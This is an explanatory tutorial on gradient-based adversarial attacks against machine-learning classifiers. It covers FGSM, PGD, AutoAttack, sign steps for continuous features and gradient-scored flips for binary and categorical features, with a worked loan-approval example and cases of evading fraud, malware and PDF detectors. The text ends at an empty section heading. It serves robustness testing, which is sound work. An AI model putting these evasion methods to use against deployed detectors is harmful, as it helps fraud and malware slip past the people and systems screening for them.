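# Gradient-based adversarial perturbation of continuous and discrete features: sign steps and value flips

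## Continuous features, discrete features and the loss gradient

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning model's input, within stated limits, chosen to make the model's output wrong. The changed input is an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats the usual illustration from image recognition, in which a network labels a picture "panda". After someone slightly adjusts the pixel values, the network gives a different label, although the two pictures look identical to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such changes by searching for those that most increased the network's prediction error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described them as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations"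 and noted that the wrong answers often come with high confidence.

A small change to a record can make a model that works on tabular data misclassify it. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the example of a fraud detector that passes a fraudulent payment once the amount goes from 100 to 101 euros. An amount of money is a continuous feature, or close to one. In a sign-gradient step, the tester moves every continuous feature by a fixed amount in the direction that should increase the model's loss. A record also holds discrete features, such as the type of merchant or whether the customer has defaulted before. The tester can't change these gradually and instead replaces one value with another, which is called a flip. Both methods use the gradient of the model's loss to choose the change.

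### Why testers look for adversarial perturbations

Ordinary accuracy testing assumes that the inputs a model receives in use resemble those in the test set. A spammer who rewrites messages to get past a filter deliberately breaks that assumption. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) therefore advise system designers to find weaknesses before an adversary does, measure how much damage they allow, and work on countermeasures if it is large. The test can be untargeted, where any wrong answer counts as a success, or targeted, where only one particular wrong answer does.

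Testers can use gradient methods to learn how badly a model can fail within the stated limits, but these methods are a poorer guide to what attackers will do. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a study of a commercial phishing page detector. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation.

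### The loss gradient

The loss is a number that measures how far a model's output for a given input is from the correct answer. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters while the data stay fixed. In an adversarial test, the tester keeps the parameters fixed and looks for changes to the input that raise the loss.

Write the input as a list of features x₁, x₂, …, x_d and the loss as L. The loss gradient g is the list of partial derivatives

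g_i = ∂L/∂x_i.

Each entry is a local rate of change with the other inputs held fixed, as *Adversarial Examples* (2018) puts it. If g_i is 3, an increase of 0.01 in feature i raises the loss by about 0.03. If g_i is −3, a decrease of 0.01 has that effect. For a change δ that touches several features at once, the separate effects add up:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

The first-order estimate of the change in loss assumes that the gradient stays constant as the feature changes. This is nearly true for a tiny move on a smooth model, but may be quite false for a jump from 0 to 1.

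A linear classifier scores an input by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. Biggio and colleagues point out that the gradient of this score is the list of weights. The loss depends on the input only through the score, so its gradient is the same list multiplied by a single number. In a neural network, the gradient of the score varies with the input, and software computes it with the chain rule, multiplying the derivatives of successive layers from the output back to the input.

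Each entry of g depends on the units of its feature. For the same model, the gradient with respect to income is a thousand times smaller when income is in euros than when it is in thousands of euros. To find which feature matters most, a tester first has to put the features on a common scale, usually by dividing each one by the width of its permitted range.

### White-box tests and surrogate models

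Computing g requires the model's parameters, and a test in which the tester has them is called a white-box test. NIST's definition also includes access to the training data and training settings, but the parameters and architecture are enough to compute g. Outside attackers seldom have either, but NIST's reason for running white-box tests is that they show how well a system withstands a worst-case adversary. In a black-box test, the tester can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box tests give the tester a level of access between these two.

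Some models have no useful gradient even when all their parameters are known. A decision tree compares features with thresholds, so its output jumps only at the thresholds and its derivative is zero almost everywhere else. This matters for financial data, where *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for risk-assessment models, lists tree-based production models as one of the conditions of real fraud detection.

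In both situations the tester can train a surrogate, a second model that supplies the gradients. Biggio and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. Collect samples from the same kind of source as the target's training data.
2. Submit them to the target and record the labels it returns.
3. Train the surrogate on those labels instead of the true ones, since the aim is to copy the target, mistakes included.
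4. Compute perturbations on the surrogate, then try them on the target.

The last step can work because adversarial perturbations often carry over from one model to another. Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one network can also mislead a second network trained on different data. According to work cited by NIST, how often this happens depends on the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. A failed surrogate test is therefore hard to interpret, because the target may be robust or the surrogate's gradients may have pointed in the wrong direction.

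An attack described as "white-box" may use the gradients of a model other than its target. Chen, Picek and colleagues (2023), in *Momentum Gradient-based Untargeted Attack on Hypergraph Neural Networks*, call their method white-box because it uses the gradients of a surrogate. The target networks are trained afterwards, on the altered data.

### What a small change means for each kind of feature

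A real-valued feature, such as a ratio of debt to income, can change by any amount, however small. If 0.50 is a valid value, so is 0.501. Pixel values are nearly continuous, and NIST cites their continuous domain as the reason gradient methods apply directly to images.

Integer and ordered features have a direction but also a smallest step. A count of late payments can go from 2 to 3, but a value of 2.3 is meaningless. The step size matters more when it is large relative to the feature's range. A balance in cents has such fine steps that a tester can treat it as continuous and round at the end. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing tool whose constrained attacks do this. The approach works less well for a count that runs from 0 to 3, because a single step covers a third of the range.

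Binary features have one alternative value, and the only possible change crosses the whole range.

Categorical features have several values with no order among them. Numbering the categories 1, 2 and 3 would falsely place the second between the other two, so the common practice is one-hot encoding, which represents each category as a row of zeros with a single 1 in that category's position. With categories A, B and C, B is (0, 1, 0). Silva and colleagues treat an input as invalid if any entry is something other than 0 or 1, or if a row does not have exactly one 1. Replacing one category with another therefore changes exactly two entries, one from 1 to 0 and one from 0 to 1. The model does not enforce these rules and will compute an output for (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), although no record could contain such a row.

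The idea of a small change fails for discrete features such as API calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. Some malware detectors read the sequence of these calls. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, give the example of WriteFile, which writes to a file. ReadFile is a different operation on the same medium, while RegSetValueEx is a similar operation on a different medium, the system registry. No distance measure could establish which of the two is closer to WriteFile, and substituting either one may stop the program from doing its job.

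Many neural networks replace the one-hot row with a learned embedding, a list of real numbers that training assigns to each category or word. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) treats both as encodings that turn discrete values into numerical vectors. Embeddings look continuous, and a gradient step in them is easy to compute, but the vocabulary is finite. As Rosenberg and colleagues say of word embeddings, an attacker cannot set the coordinates at will, because almost every point in the space belongs to no word. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) describes one way around this, in which the attacker moves along the signs of the gradient and then takes the closest word vector. Closeness in an embedding reflects how the model learned to use two values in training, so swapping them may still be a large change in the real world.

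Every one of these features has a gradient because the model computes with numbers throughout. For a discrete feature, the gradient describes small changes that are impossible to make, but the tester can use it to rank the possible replacements.

The literature has no settled name for such a replacement. In their abstract, Chen and colleagues use "direct modification" for discrete data and "sign gradient" for continuous data, but in the body of the paper they use the term direct inversion, which for a binary feature means replacing x by 1 − x. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) describes HotFlip, an attack on text classifiers that flips one character in a word. "Direct modification" is best read as a description of the operation, and searching for it as a method name will miss most of the relevant work.

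### The feasible set

The feasible set contains all the inputs that the tester may produce from a given input. For an image, every pixel must stay within its valid range and within a small distance of its original value. Records have more rules, which Dyrmishi and colleagues sort into three groups. Mutability rules specify which features must stay the same, such as date of birth. Structural rules specify the form of each feature, so that age is a whole number from 0 to 120 and a one-hot row has exactly one 1. Dependencies are rules that relate features to each other. For example, if total debt is the sum of mortgage debt and card debt, a tester who raises one part must also raise the total.

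Some constraints let a feature change in only one direction. Biggio and colleagues studied the detection of malicious PDF files, where an attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove it, so certain features can only increase. Respecting such constraints also matters in finance because, as *FraudBench* notes, a system can often reject an invalid record before it reaches the model. A perturbation that breaks the constraints is then weak evidence of the risk in actual use.

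Writing down the dependencies is the hard part. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses an attack called CaFA, which takes the structural rules from the feature definitions and mines the dependencies from the data, as statements that certain combinations of values never occur together. A combination can be missing from the sample because it is impossible or merely because it is rare. If it is merely rare, the mined rule excludes inputs that an attacker could submit.

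### Three measures of size

Within the feasible set the tester sets a budget, a limit on the size of the perturbation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists the three measures in wide use. For a change δ they are:

- L∞, the largest single change: the maximum of |δ_i| over all features
- L2, the Euclidean length: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)
- L0, the number of features changed: the count of features for which δ_i is not zero

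If a perturbation changes one feature by 0.3, another by 0.4 and no others, its size is 0.4 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 2 in L0. An L∞ budget lets every feature change a little, which suits sign-gradient steps. An L0 budget suits value flips because it limits how many values can be replaced, but not how much each one changes.

L∞ and L2 combine features, so they make sense only when the features share a scale. *Foolbox* (2017), a software toolbox for robustness tests, divides every value by the difference between the largest and smallest allowed value before it measures distance. In a one-hot encoding, replacing one category with another has an L∞ of 1, an L2 of √2 (about 1.41), and an L0 of 2 if the tester counts entries or 1 if the tester counts features. Counting features matches the idea of a flip, because the applicant or attacker has changed one fact.

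A perturbation that is small by these measures is not necessarily harmless. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". The L0 distance is 1, the smallest possible change, but the applicant is now a riskier borrower whom the lender would be right to refuse, so a changed prediction is not a model error. Conversely, Rosenberg and colleagues observe that a malware author can append any number of strings to a file without anyone noticing, so a large perturbation may have no drawback for the attacker. They add that there is not yet a numerical measure of how hard a feature is to change, and that testers rely on expert judgement.

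### A loan model as a worked example

A model with five features is small enough to work through by hand and still has both kinds. It computes a score

z = −1 + 2u − 1.5v + 0.8a − 0.6c + k

and rejects the application when z is above 0. One applicant has the values in the last column.

| Feature | Kind | Permitted values | Term in z | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u, debt ratio | real-valued, scaled | 0 to 1 | 2u | 0.5 |
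| v, income | real-valued, scaled | 0 to 1 | −1.5v | 0.4 |
| a, past default | binary | 0 or 1 | 0.8a | 1 |
| c, guarantor | binary | 0 or 1 | −0.6c | 0 |
| category | categorical | A, B or C | k = 0.5, 0 or −0.9 | A |

In one-hot form the applicant's category is (1, 0, 0), and the three columns have the weights 0.5, 0 and −0.9. The terms add up to z = 0.7, so the model rejects the application. Suppose that rejection is the correct answer. The loss is then

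L = log(1 + exp(−z)),

which is close to 0 when z is large and rises as z falls. Raising the loss and lowering the score are the same task here, and a perturbation succeeds once it brings z down to 0 or below while rejection remains the right decision.

The tester still has to choose the feasible set. One who treats a past default as fixed will hold a at 1. Another may let a flip to see how much the decision would change if the credit file were wrong.

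## Continuous features: stepping by the sign of the gradient

The loan model has two continuous features, the debt ratio u and the income v. Suppose the tester may change each by at most 0.1. With the first-order estimate of the loss, choosing the direction and distance becomes a small optimisation problem. Its solution has the same form for two features as for a million.

### Deriving the step

Let δ_j be the change to feature j and e the L∞ budget, the most that any one feature may move. The tester wants to maximise the predicted gain in loss,

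g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d, subject to |δ_j| ≤ e for every j.

The limit applies to each feature separately, so the tester can maximise each term on its own. The term g_jδ_j can never exceed e|g_j|, and it reaches that value when δ_j has size e and the same sign as g_j. The solution is therefore

δ = e·sign(g), with a predicted gain of e(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|),

where the sign is +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A large gradient entry adds more to the gain than a small one, but both features move equally far.

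An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a longer move in one feature leaves less for the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the predicted gain is at most the length of g times the length of δ, and it reaches that maximum only when δ points the same way as g. Writing ‖g‖₂ for the length of g, the solution is

δ = e·g/‖g‖₂, with a predicted gain of e‖g‖₂.

The L2 step keeps the gradient's proportions. With g = (3, 4) and e = 0.1, the L∞ step is (0.1, 0.1) and the L2 step is (0.06, 0.08). The L∞ step has the larger predicted gain, 0.7 against 0.5, but only because its limit allows a longer move. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, calls the one-step L2 version Fast Gradient L2. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists another variant, Fast Gradient Value, which uses the gradient itself instead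 of its sign.

### Why many tiny changes add up

The gain under an L∞ budget is a sum over all features, so it grows with the number of features even when e stays fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues show this for a linear model. If the model has n features and its weights have an average size of m, a sign step changes the score by e·m·n. With e = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the score changes by 0.002 for two features and by 0.784 for the 784 pixels of an image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In both cases, no feature changes by more than 0.01, which for a pixel is a hundredth of its range.

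Random noise of the same size does far less, because the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights are equal in size, the typical change is e·m·√n, or 0.028 in the MNIST case, which is 28 times smaller. Adding random noise during training also did little to protect networks from sign steps. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with noise added, sign steps still fooled them on 86.2% of test images with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

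They concluded that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples. Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. The argument works best for small perturbation budgets. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that as perturbations grow, the successful ones align less with the gradient direction, and some even point partly against it.

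Tabular models usually have far fewer inputs than image models, so the effect of a sign step adds up over fewer features, and each feature may need to change much more to reverse a decision.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues used the derivation as a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Applied to a record, it runs as follows:

1. Compute the loss gradient g at the input x, using the correct label.
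2. Add e·sign(g) to the continuous features and leave the discrete ones alone.
3. Replace any value outside its valid range with the nearest valid value.
4. Run the model on the result and compare its answer with the correct label.

For a targeted test, the tester computes the gradient of the loss for the chosen wrong label and subtracts the step to lower that loss.

In the loan example, the loss changes with the score at the rate −1/(1 + exp(z)), which is −0.332 at z = 0.7. Multiplying by the weights 2 and −1.5 gives g_u = −0.664 and g_v = 0.498. With e = 0.1, u goes down to 0.4 and v goes up to 0.5. The score falls from 0.7 to 0.35, with 0.2 of the drop coming from the debt ratio and 0.15 from income. It is still above 0, so the model still rejects the application. The loss rises by 0.130, more than the first-order estimate of 0.116, because the loss gets steeper as the score falls.

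Because this model's score is linear, the sign step is the worst change available, and its failure proves that no other change of up to 0.1 in each of u and v can reverse the decision. The smallest budget that can is the score divided by the sum of the weight sizes, 0.7/3.5 = 0.2, which takes u to 0.3 and v to 0.6. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the sign step is also the worst case for logistic regression in general. Their logistic model for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% after sign steps with e = 0.25. For a neural network, a failed FGSM test shows only that this one perturbation did not work.

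In the method's first tests on larger problems, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of perturbed MNIST images at e = 0.25, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the perturbed images at e = 0.1.

The budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the pixel range, whereas 0.007 was enough for the panda picture. Goodfellow and colleagues justify the larger value by arguing that an MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink and that people can still read the perturbed digits.

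Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network on FGSM examples, a defence now called adversarial training, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The lower rate was measured against the same one-step attack used in training. When Mądry and colleagues repeated this kind of training with large perturbation budgets, the networks learned to handle only the narrow set of inputs that FGSM produces and had no robustness against a multi-step attack.

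### Projected gradient descent

FGSM uses the gradient at the starting point for the entire move. In a nonlinear model, the gradient may change sign along the way, and the rest of the step then lowers the loss. Results on ImageNet photographs are consistent with this. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports that the error rate under FGSM stayed at around 63% to 69% as the budget increased from 2 to 32 pixel levels.

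Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes up. Mądry and colleagues use this version for an L∞ budget:

1. Choose a starting point at random within e of the original input.
2. Compute the loss gradient at the current point.
3. Move every continuous feature by a step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
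4. Project the result, which means moving it to the nearest point of the feasible set. Any feature more than e from its original value goes back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then test the model on the result.
6. Repeat the whole run from other random starts if time allows.

Under an L2 budget, the tester steps along g/‖g‖₂ instead. If the total change δ is then longer than e, the tester multiplies it by e/‖δ‖₂ to reduce its length to e.

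Mądry and colleagues found that an ordinary MNIST network classified 99.2% of clean images correctly but only 6.4% of them after FGSM perturbation with e = 0.3. They then trained a network on PGD examples and attacked it with increasing effort. It classified 98.8% of clean images correctly, and its accuracy under attack was as follows.

| Attack on the trained MNIST network | Steps | Starts | Accuracy |
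|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The gap between one-step and multi-step attacks was wider on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 8 pixel levels out of 255, a trained network's accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean images to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps.

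"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images to see whether it was missing much worse perturbations. The runs ended at different points, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The paper conjectured that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies only on gradients.

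### What recent evaluations use

Later tests supported the conjecture for networks trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, but not for defences in general. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested 49 published deterministic models. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy under attack of 44.04%, compared with a reported 47.04%. Another defence's accuracy fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. Accuracy was lower than published for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them.

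The AutoAttack tool combines four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2e and checks its progress at set points, the first after 22% of the iterations. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After each halving, it restarts from the best point found. The two versions maximise different losses because the usual loss can give almost no gradient when a model is very confident. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients.

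The automatic step size was only a small part of the improvement. With the usual loss, the best fixed-step version of PGD reduced average accuracy over 43 models to 54.84%, and Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00%. With the new loss, Auto-PGD reduced it to 48.53%. Testers who tune the step size carefully may therefore still be maximising the wrong loss.

AutoAttack remains in wide use. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models. Researchers do not always run it in full. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, tests a quarter of the images and cuts the steps from 100 to 40. The comparison between models in that study is fair because they all face the same settings, but a full run could produce lower accuracies.

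*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) proposes a single attack, PMA, and compares it with an ensemble of 17 attacks. On the top-ranked CIFAR-10 models, their robustness estimates differ by less than one percentage point. The paper recommends combining PMA with a targeted version of Auto-PGD.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) objects to testing at a single budget. The researchers use minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that makes the model wrong, and plot the share of inputs still classified correctly at every value of e. Two models' curves can cross, so the more robust model at one budget may be the weaker at another. When they moved AutoAttack away from its usual L∞ budget on ImageNet, all ten models changed rank by at least two places.

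Their attack ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 unseen models under L∞ and on 12 of 13 under L2, using up to 12,000 forward and backward passes per input. Their L∞ margins were all below one point on an index where 100 is the best result of the whole attack pool, and they had to interpolate AutoAttack's curve from ten budgets. They therefore make a stronger case for reporting a curve than for replacing AutoAttack at a fixed L∞ budget.

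One of their attacks is a modified Auto-PGD that sets its first radius with a first-order estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. For the loan applicant, that estimate is the 0.2 found above.

### Choosing the settings

With sign steps, every feature moves a distance α, whatever the size of the gradient. Mądry and colleagues chose sign steps partly for this convenience. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking PGD Attack* that α is much harder to choose without the sign. They tuned α over seven values between 0.2e and 2e for sign steps, but had to search from 1 to 30,000 and beyond for raw gradient steps, because the gradients with respect to the input are so small.

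The search can move a feature no farther than the step size times the number of steps. Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, a total of 0.4 for a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10 they trained with 7 steps of 2 pixel levels, a total of 14 for a budget of 8. For a budget e, the total must be at least 2e for a feature to cross from one end of its permitted interval to the other. Steps that are too long make features jump back and forth between the limits. Croce and Hein compared step sizes of e/10, e/4 and 2e across 43 image models. The strongest fixed-step attack was most often e/4 with momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next. That makes e/4 a sensible first value, though a tester with tabular data should try others.

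More steps help until the loss levels off. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations, often below the best value, so a high step count is poor evidence of a strong attack. If accuracy under attack stops falling, the tester should change the step size and add random starts before accepting the result.

Random starts help when the loss has many separate peaks. In the MNIST experiment, 20 starts of 40 steps each reduced accuracy to 90.4%, compared with 91.8% for a single run of 100 steps, but took eight times as many steps. The tester should count an input as broken if any start succeeds, since averaging over starts would hide the worst case. Restarts don't help on the loan model because its gradient has the same signs everywhere.

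Clipping keeps each value in its valid range. For an L∞ budget, the tester can combine clipping with the projection by setting feature j's lower bound to the larger of its minimum and x_j − e, and its upper bound to the smaller of its maximum and x_j + e. An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.03 can lower it only to 0, which reduces the score by 0.06 instead of the 0.2 possible without clipping. Clipping at every step keeps the attack from following gradients at inputs that could never occur. Whole-number features also need rounding.

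If the tester has not rescaled the features, a single e can leave some of them almost untouched. Suppose the loan model took income in euros, with a range of 0 to 100,000, while the debt ratio still ran from 0 to 1. A step of 0.1 would then change income by ten cents and have practically no effect through that feature, leaving the score at about 0.5 instead of 0.35. Instead of rescaling, the tester can give each feature its own radius e_j. The derivation hardly changes:

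δ_j = e_j·sign(g_j), with a predicted gain of e₁|g₁| + e₂|g₂| + … + e_d|g_d|.

A radius of 10,000 euros for income restores the score of 0.35. A radius of zero holds a feature fixed. In PGD, each feature also needs a step size proportional to its radius.

Separate radii can reflect how easily each feature can be manipulated, as well as its units. If an applicant can easily overstate income but the lender checks debts closely, the tester might allow a change of 0.2 for income and 0.05 for the debt ratio. The change in income then lowers the score by 0.3 and the change in the debt ratio lowers it by 0.1, which brings it to 0.3.

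In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) built such limits into adversarial training by giving each feature a weight and dividing e by it. They tried several rules for setting the weights. One gives larger limits to features that correlate more strongly with the label, and another allows changes only in features that known attacks affect. They also tried the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the spread of each feature and for correlations between features. In malware detection, credit-risk prediction and spam detection, models trained with non-uniform limits withstood attacks better than models trained with uniform ones, at about the same average perturbation size.

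That evidence is about training. A tester may need different radii, because a feature that correlates strongly with the label may still be hard for an attacker to alter. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) argues that in tabular data the main constraint should be the adversary's cost, since similarity to the original record may be irrelevant. Radii based on cost fit the loan case better, though someone still has to estimate the cost of each change. Discrete features need a separate budget.

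### What the sign discards

Taking the sign discards the relative sizes of the gradient entries, but the derivation shows that no other single step within an L∞ budget has a higher predicted gain.

Over several steps it can cost something. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) points out that in two dimensions a sign step has only eight possible directions, so the search may follow a poor route. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) measures the mismatch by the angle θ between the gradient and its sign. When no entry of g is zero,

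cos θ = (|g₁| + … + |g_d|) / (√d · ‖g‖₂).

A cosine of 1 means the two directions agree. For u and v in the loan example, the cosine is 0.99 because their weights are similar in size. If one of 100 features has a gradient of 1 and the rest have gradients of 0.01, the cosine drops to about 0.2, an angle of nearly 80 degrees. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) reviews several methods that respond to this criticism by scaling the gradient or using it raw.

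Simply removing the sign from PGD usually weakens the attack. Yang and colleagues tested this on a robust CIFAR-10 network with seven steps. Ordinary PGD lowered accuracy to 43.19% and pushed 86.9% of the pixel changes to the limit. With the raw gradient, accuracy was 44.54% and only 59.1% of the changes reached the limit, partly because clipping after each step erases the differences in size that the raw gradient preserves. Their own method keeps a running total that may exceed the limit and clips only the copy it feeds to the model, which lowered accuracy to 42.88%. Across their other seven-step tests, the advantage over ordinary PGD was mostly below one percentage point, so using the sign loses little under an L∞ budget.

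The loss is larger when only a few features may change. In the 100-feature case, the one large gradient entry accounts for about half of the predicted gain, and the sign step moves 99 other features to obtain the rest. A tester with an L0 budget of one should move the feature with the largest e_j|g_j|. For the loan applicant at e = 0.1, that feature is the debt ratio. Moving it lowers the score by 0.2, while moving income would lower it by 0.15. Finding this feature requires the sizes of the gradient entries as well as their signs, so the tester should keep g after computing the step.

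## Discrete features: using the gradient to choose which values to flip

The loan applicant's past default is recorded as a 1, so it can only be changed to a 0. One gradient computation estimates how that flip would change the loss. The same computation gives estimates for every other feature, so a tester can rank thousands of possible flips without trying them.

### The flip score

A flip is a change δ like any other, so the first-order estimate applies to it. Flipping a binary feature x_j to 1 − x_j changes it by

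δ_j = (1 − x_j) − x_j = 1 − 2x_j,

which is +1 for a feature at 0 and −1 for a feature at 1. Every other entry of δ is zero, so only one term of the estimate remains. That term is the flip score:

s_j = (1 − 2x_j)·g_j.

A positive score means that the flip should raise the loss. The size of g_j alone is not enough to choose a flip, because the effect also depends on the feature's current value. For example, if a feature is at 1 and has a large positive gradient, flipping it to 0 should lower the loss.

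Changing a category from p to q puts −1 in position p of the one-hot row and +1 in position q. Two terms remain, and the flip score is

s = g_q − g_p.

Only the difference between g_q and the entry for the current category matters, so a large g_q means little on its own. The best replacement is always the category with the largest gradient entry in the row. For a whole-number feature, the same reasoning gives the new value minus the old one, multiplied by g_j.

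Models that use learned embeddings also have a gradient for each one-hot entry. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding prompts that activate chosen features of a language model, explains that looking up a word's vector in a table gives the same result as multiplying its one-hot row by the table, and that the multiplication has a derivative. If h is the gradient with respect to the embedding and v_q is the vector for word q, then g_q = h·v_q, and the flip score for replacing word p with word q is h·(v_q − v_p).

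An older rule for words, as Rosenberg and colleagues describe it, uses only signs. The attacker picks the word whose difference from the original best matches the signs of the gradient. This can lead to a weak choice. Suppose h is (1, 0.1) and two words would change the embedding by (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1). The rule picks the first word because it matches both signs and the second matches only one, even though the first has a flip score of 0.11 and the second has a score of 0.89.

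The loan applicant has four possible flips. At z = 0.7, the gradient entries are −0.265 for the default, 0.199 for the guarantor, and −0.166, 0 and 0.299 for categories A, B and C.

| Flip | Flip score | Actual rise in loss | New z | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default a from 1 to 0 | 0.265 | 0.341 | −0.1 | accept |
| Guarantor c from 0 to 1 | 0.199 | 0.241 | 0.1 | reject |
| Category A to B | 0.166 | 0.195 | 0.2 | reject |
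| Category A to C | 0.465 | 0.700 | −0.7 | accept |

All four scores are too low, as the estimate for the sign step was, but they rank the flips correctly. In a neural network, the ranking can also be wrong.

### Greedy flipping

With a budget of several flips, the number of combinations soon becomes too large to try. Choosing 5 flips out of 100 binary features already allows about 75 million combinations. The usual answer is a greedy search, which makes the most promising flip and then looks again:

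1. Compute the loss gradient g at the current input.
2. List the flips that the feasible set permits and score each one. Leave out features that have already changed, so that the search does not undo its own work.
3. If no score is positive, stop and record a failure.
4. Make the flip with the highest score.
5. Run the model. Stop if its answer is wrong or if the budget allows no more flips. Otherwise return to step 1.

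In a targeted test, the best flip has the most negative score. If a rule forces several features to change together, as when higher card debt raises total debt, the score of the joint change is the sum of the individual scores.

The search returns to step 1 after each flip because a flip can change the gradient for all the other features. In the loan model, a flip changes only the scale of the gradient, so the order of the remaining flips stays the same. In a neural network, a feature that looked harmless at first may become the best one to flip after another feature changes.

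For the loan applicant, the outcome depends on the feasible set. If every flip is allowed, the search succeeds with one flip, changing category A to C. If the tester fixes the category, the search succeeds by removing the default, which brings z to −0.1. If the default is fixed too, adding a guarantor lowers z only to 0.1, and the model's output doesn't change. If the tester allows only adding the guarantor and changing A to B, the search needs both flips, which together bring z to −0.4.

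### Choosing among permitted neighbours

Gradient-guided flipping appeared alongside the first gradient attacks on security classifiers. Biggio and colleagues noted in 2013 that ordinary gradient steps in a discrete space pass through inputs that cannot exist. They proposed moving instead to the permitted neighbour of the current input whose change best aligns with the gradient, provided it also improves the objective. This avoids running the model on every permitted neighbour, which would take many queries.

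Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, wrote this out as a formula. The attacker wants to reduce a function E, and the alignment of a neighbour y with its gradient is

(y − x)·∇E / ‖y − x‖₂.

In practice, the attacker changes the permitted feature with the largest gradient entry. The printed formula picks the neighbour with the highest alignment, which would increase E, so anyone using it to minimise E has to reverse the sign.

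Dividing by the length of the change matters when one-hot features are present. A category flip has length √2 and a binary flip has length 1, so dividing lowers the scores of category flips by about 30% relative to binary flips. If the budget limits the number of flips, there is no reason to divide. In the loan applicant example, the flips rank in the same order with or without the division.

The 2013 experiment used 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files. Each feature counted how often one of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. The attack could only increase these counts, up to a maximum of 100. The researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign files. An attacker with full knowledge of the model could almost always get past a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a weighted sum, by adding 5 to 10 keywords. Attacks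 that used a surrogate model trained on only 100 samples worked nearly as well.

On the linear model, the search kept raising the same feature until it reached its maximum and then moved to the feature with the next-largest weight. The attack succeeded much less often against neural networks, which Biggio and colleagues traced to flat regions where the gradient is close to zero and the search stops early. Adding a term that pulled the search towards known benign files made the attack succeed more often, so the low success rate without that term was poor evidence of robustness.

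### The saliency-map attack

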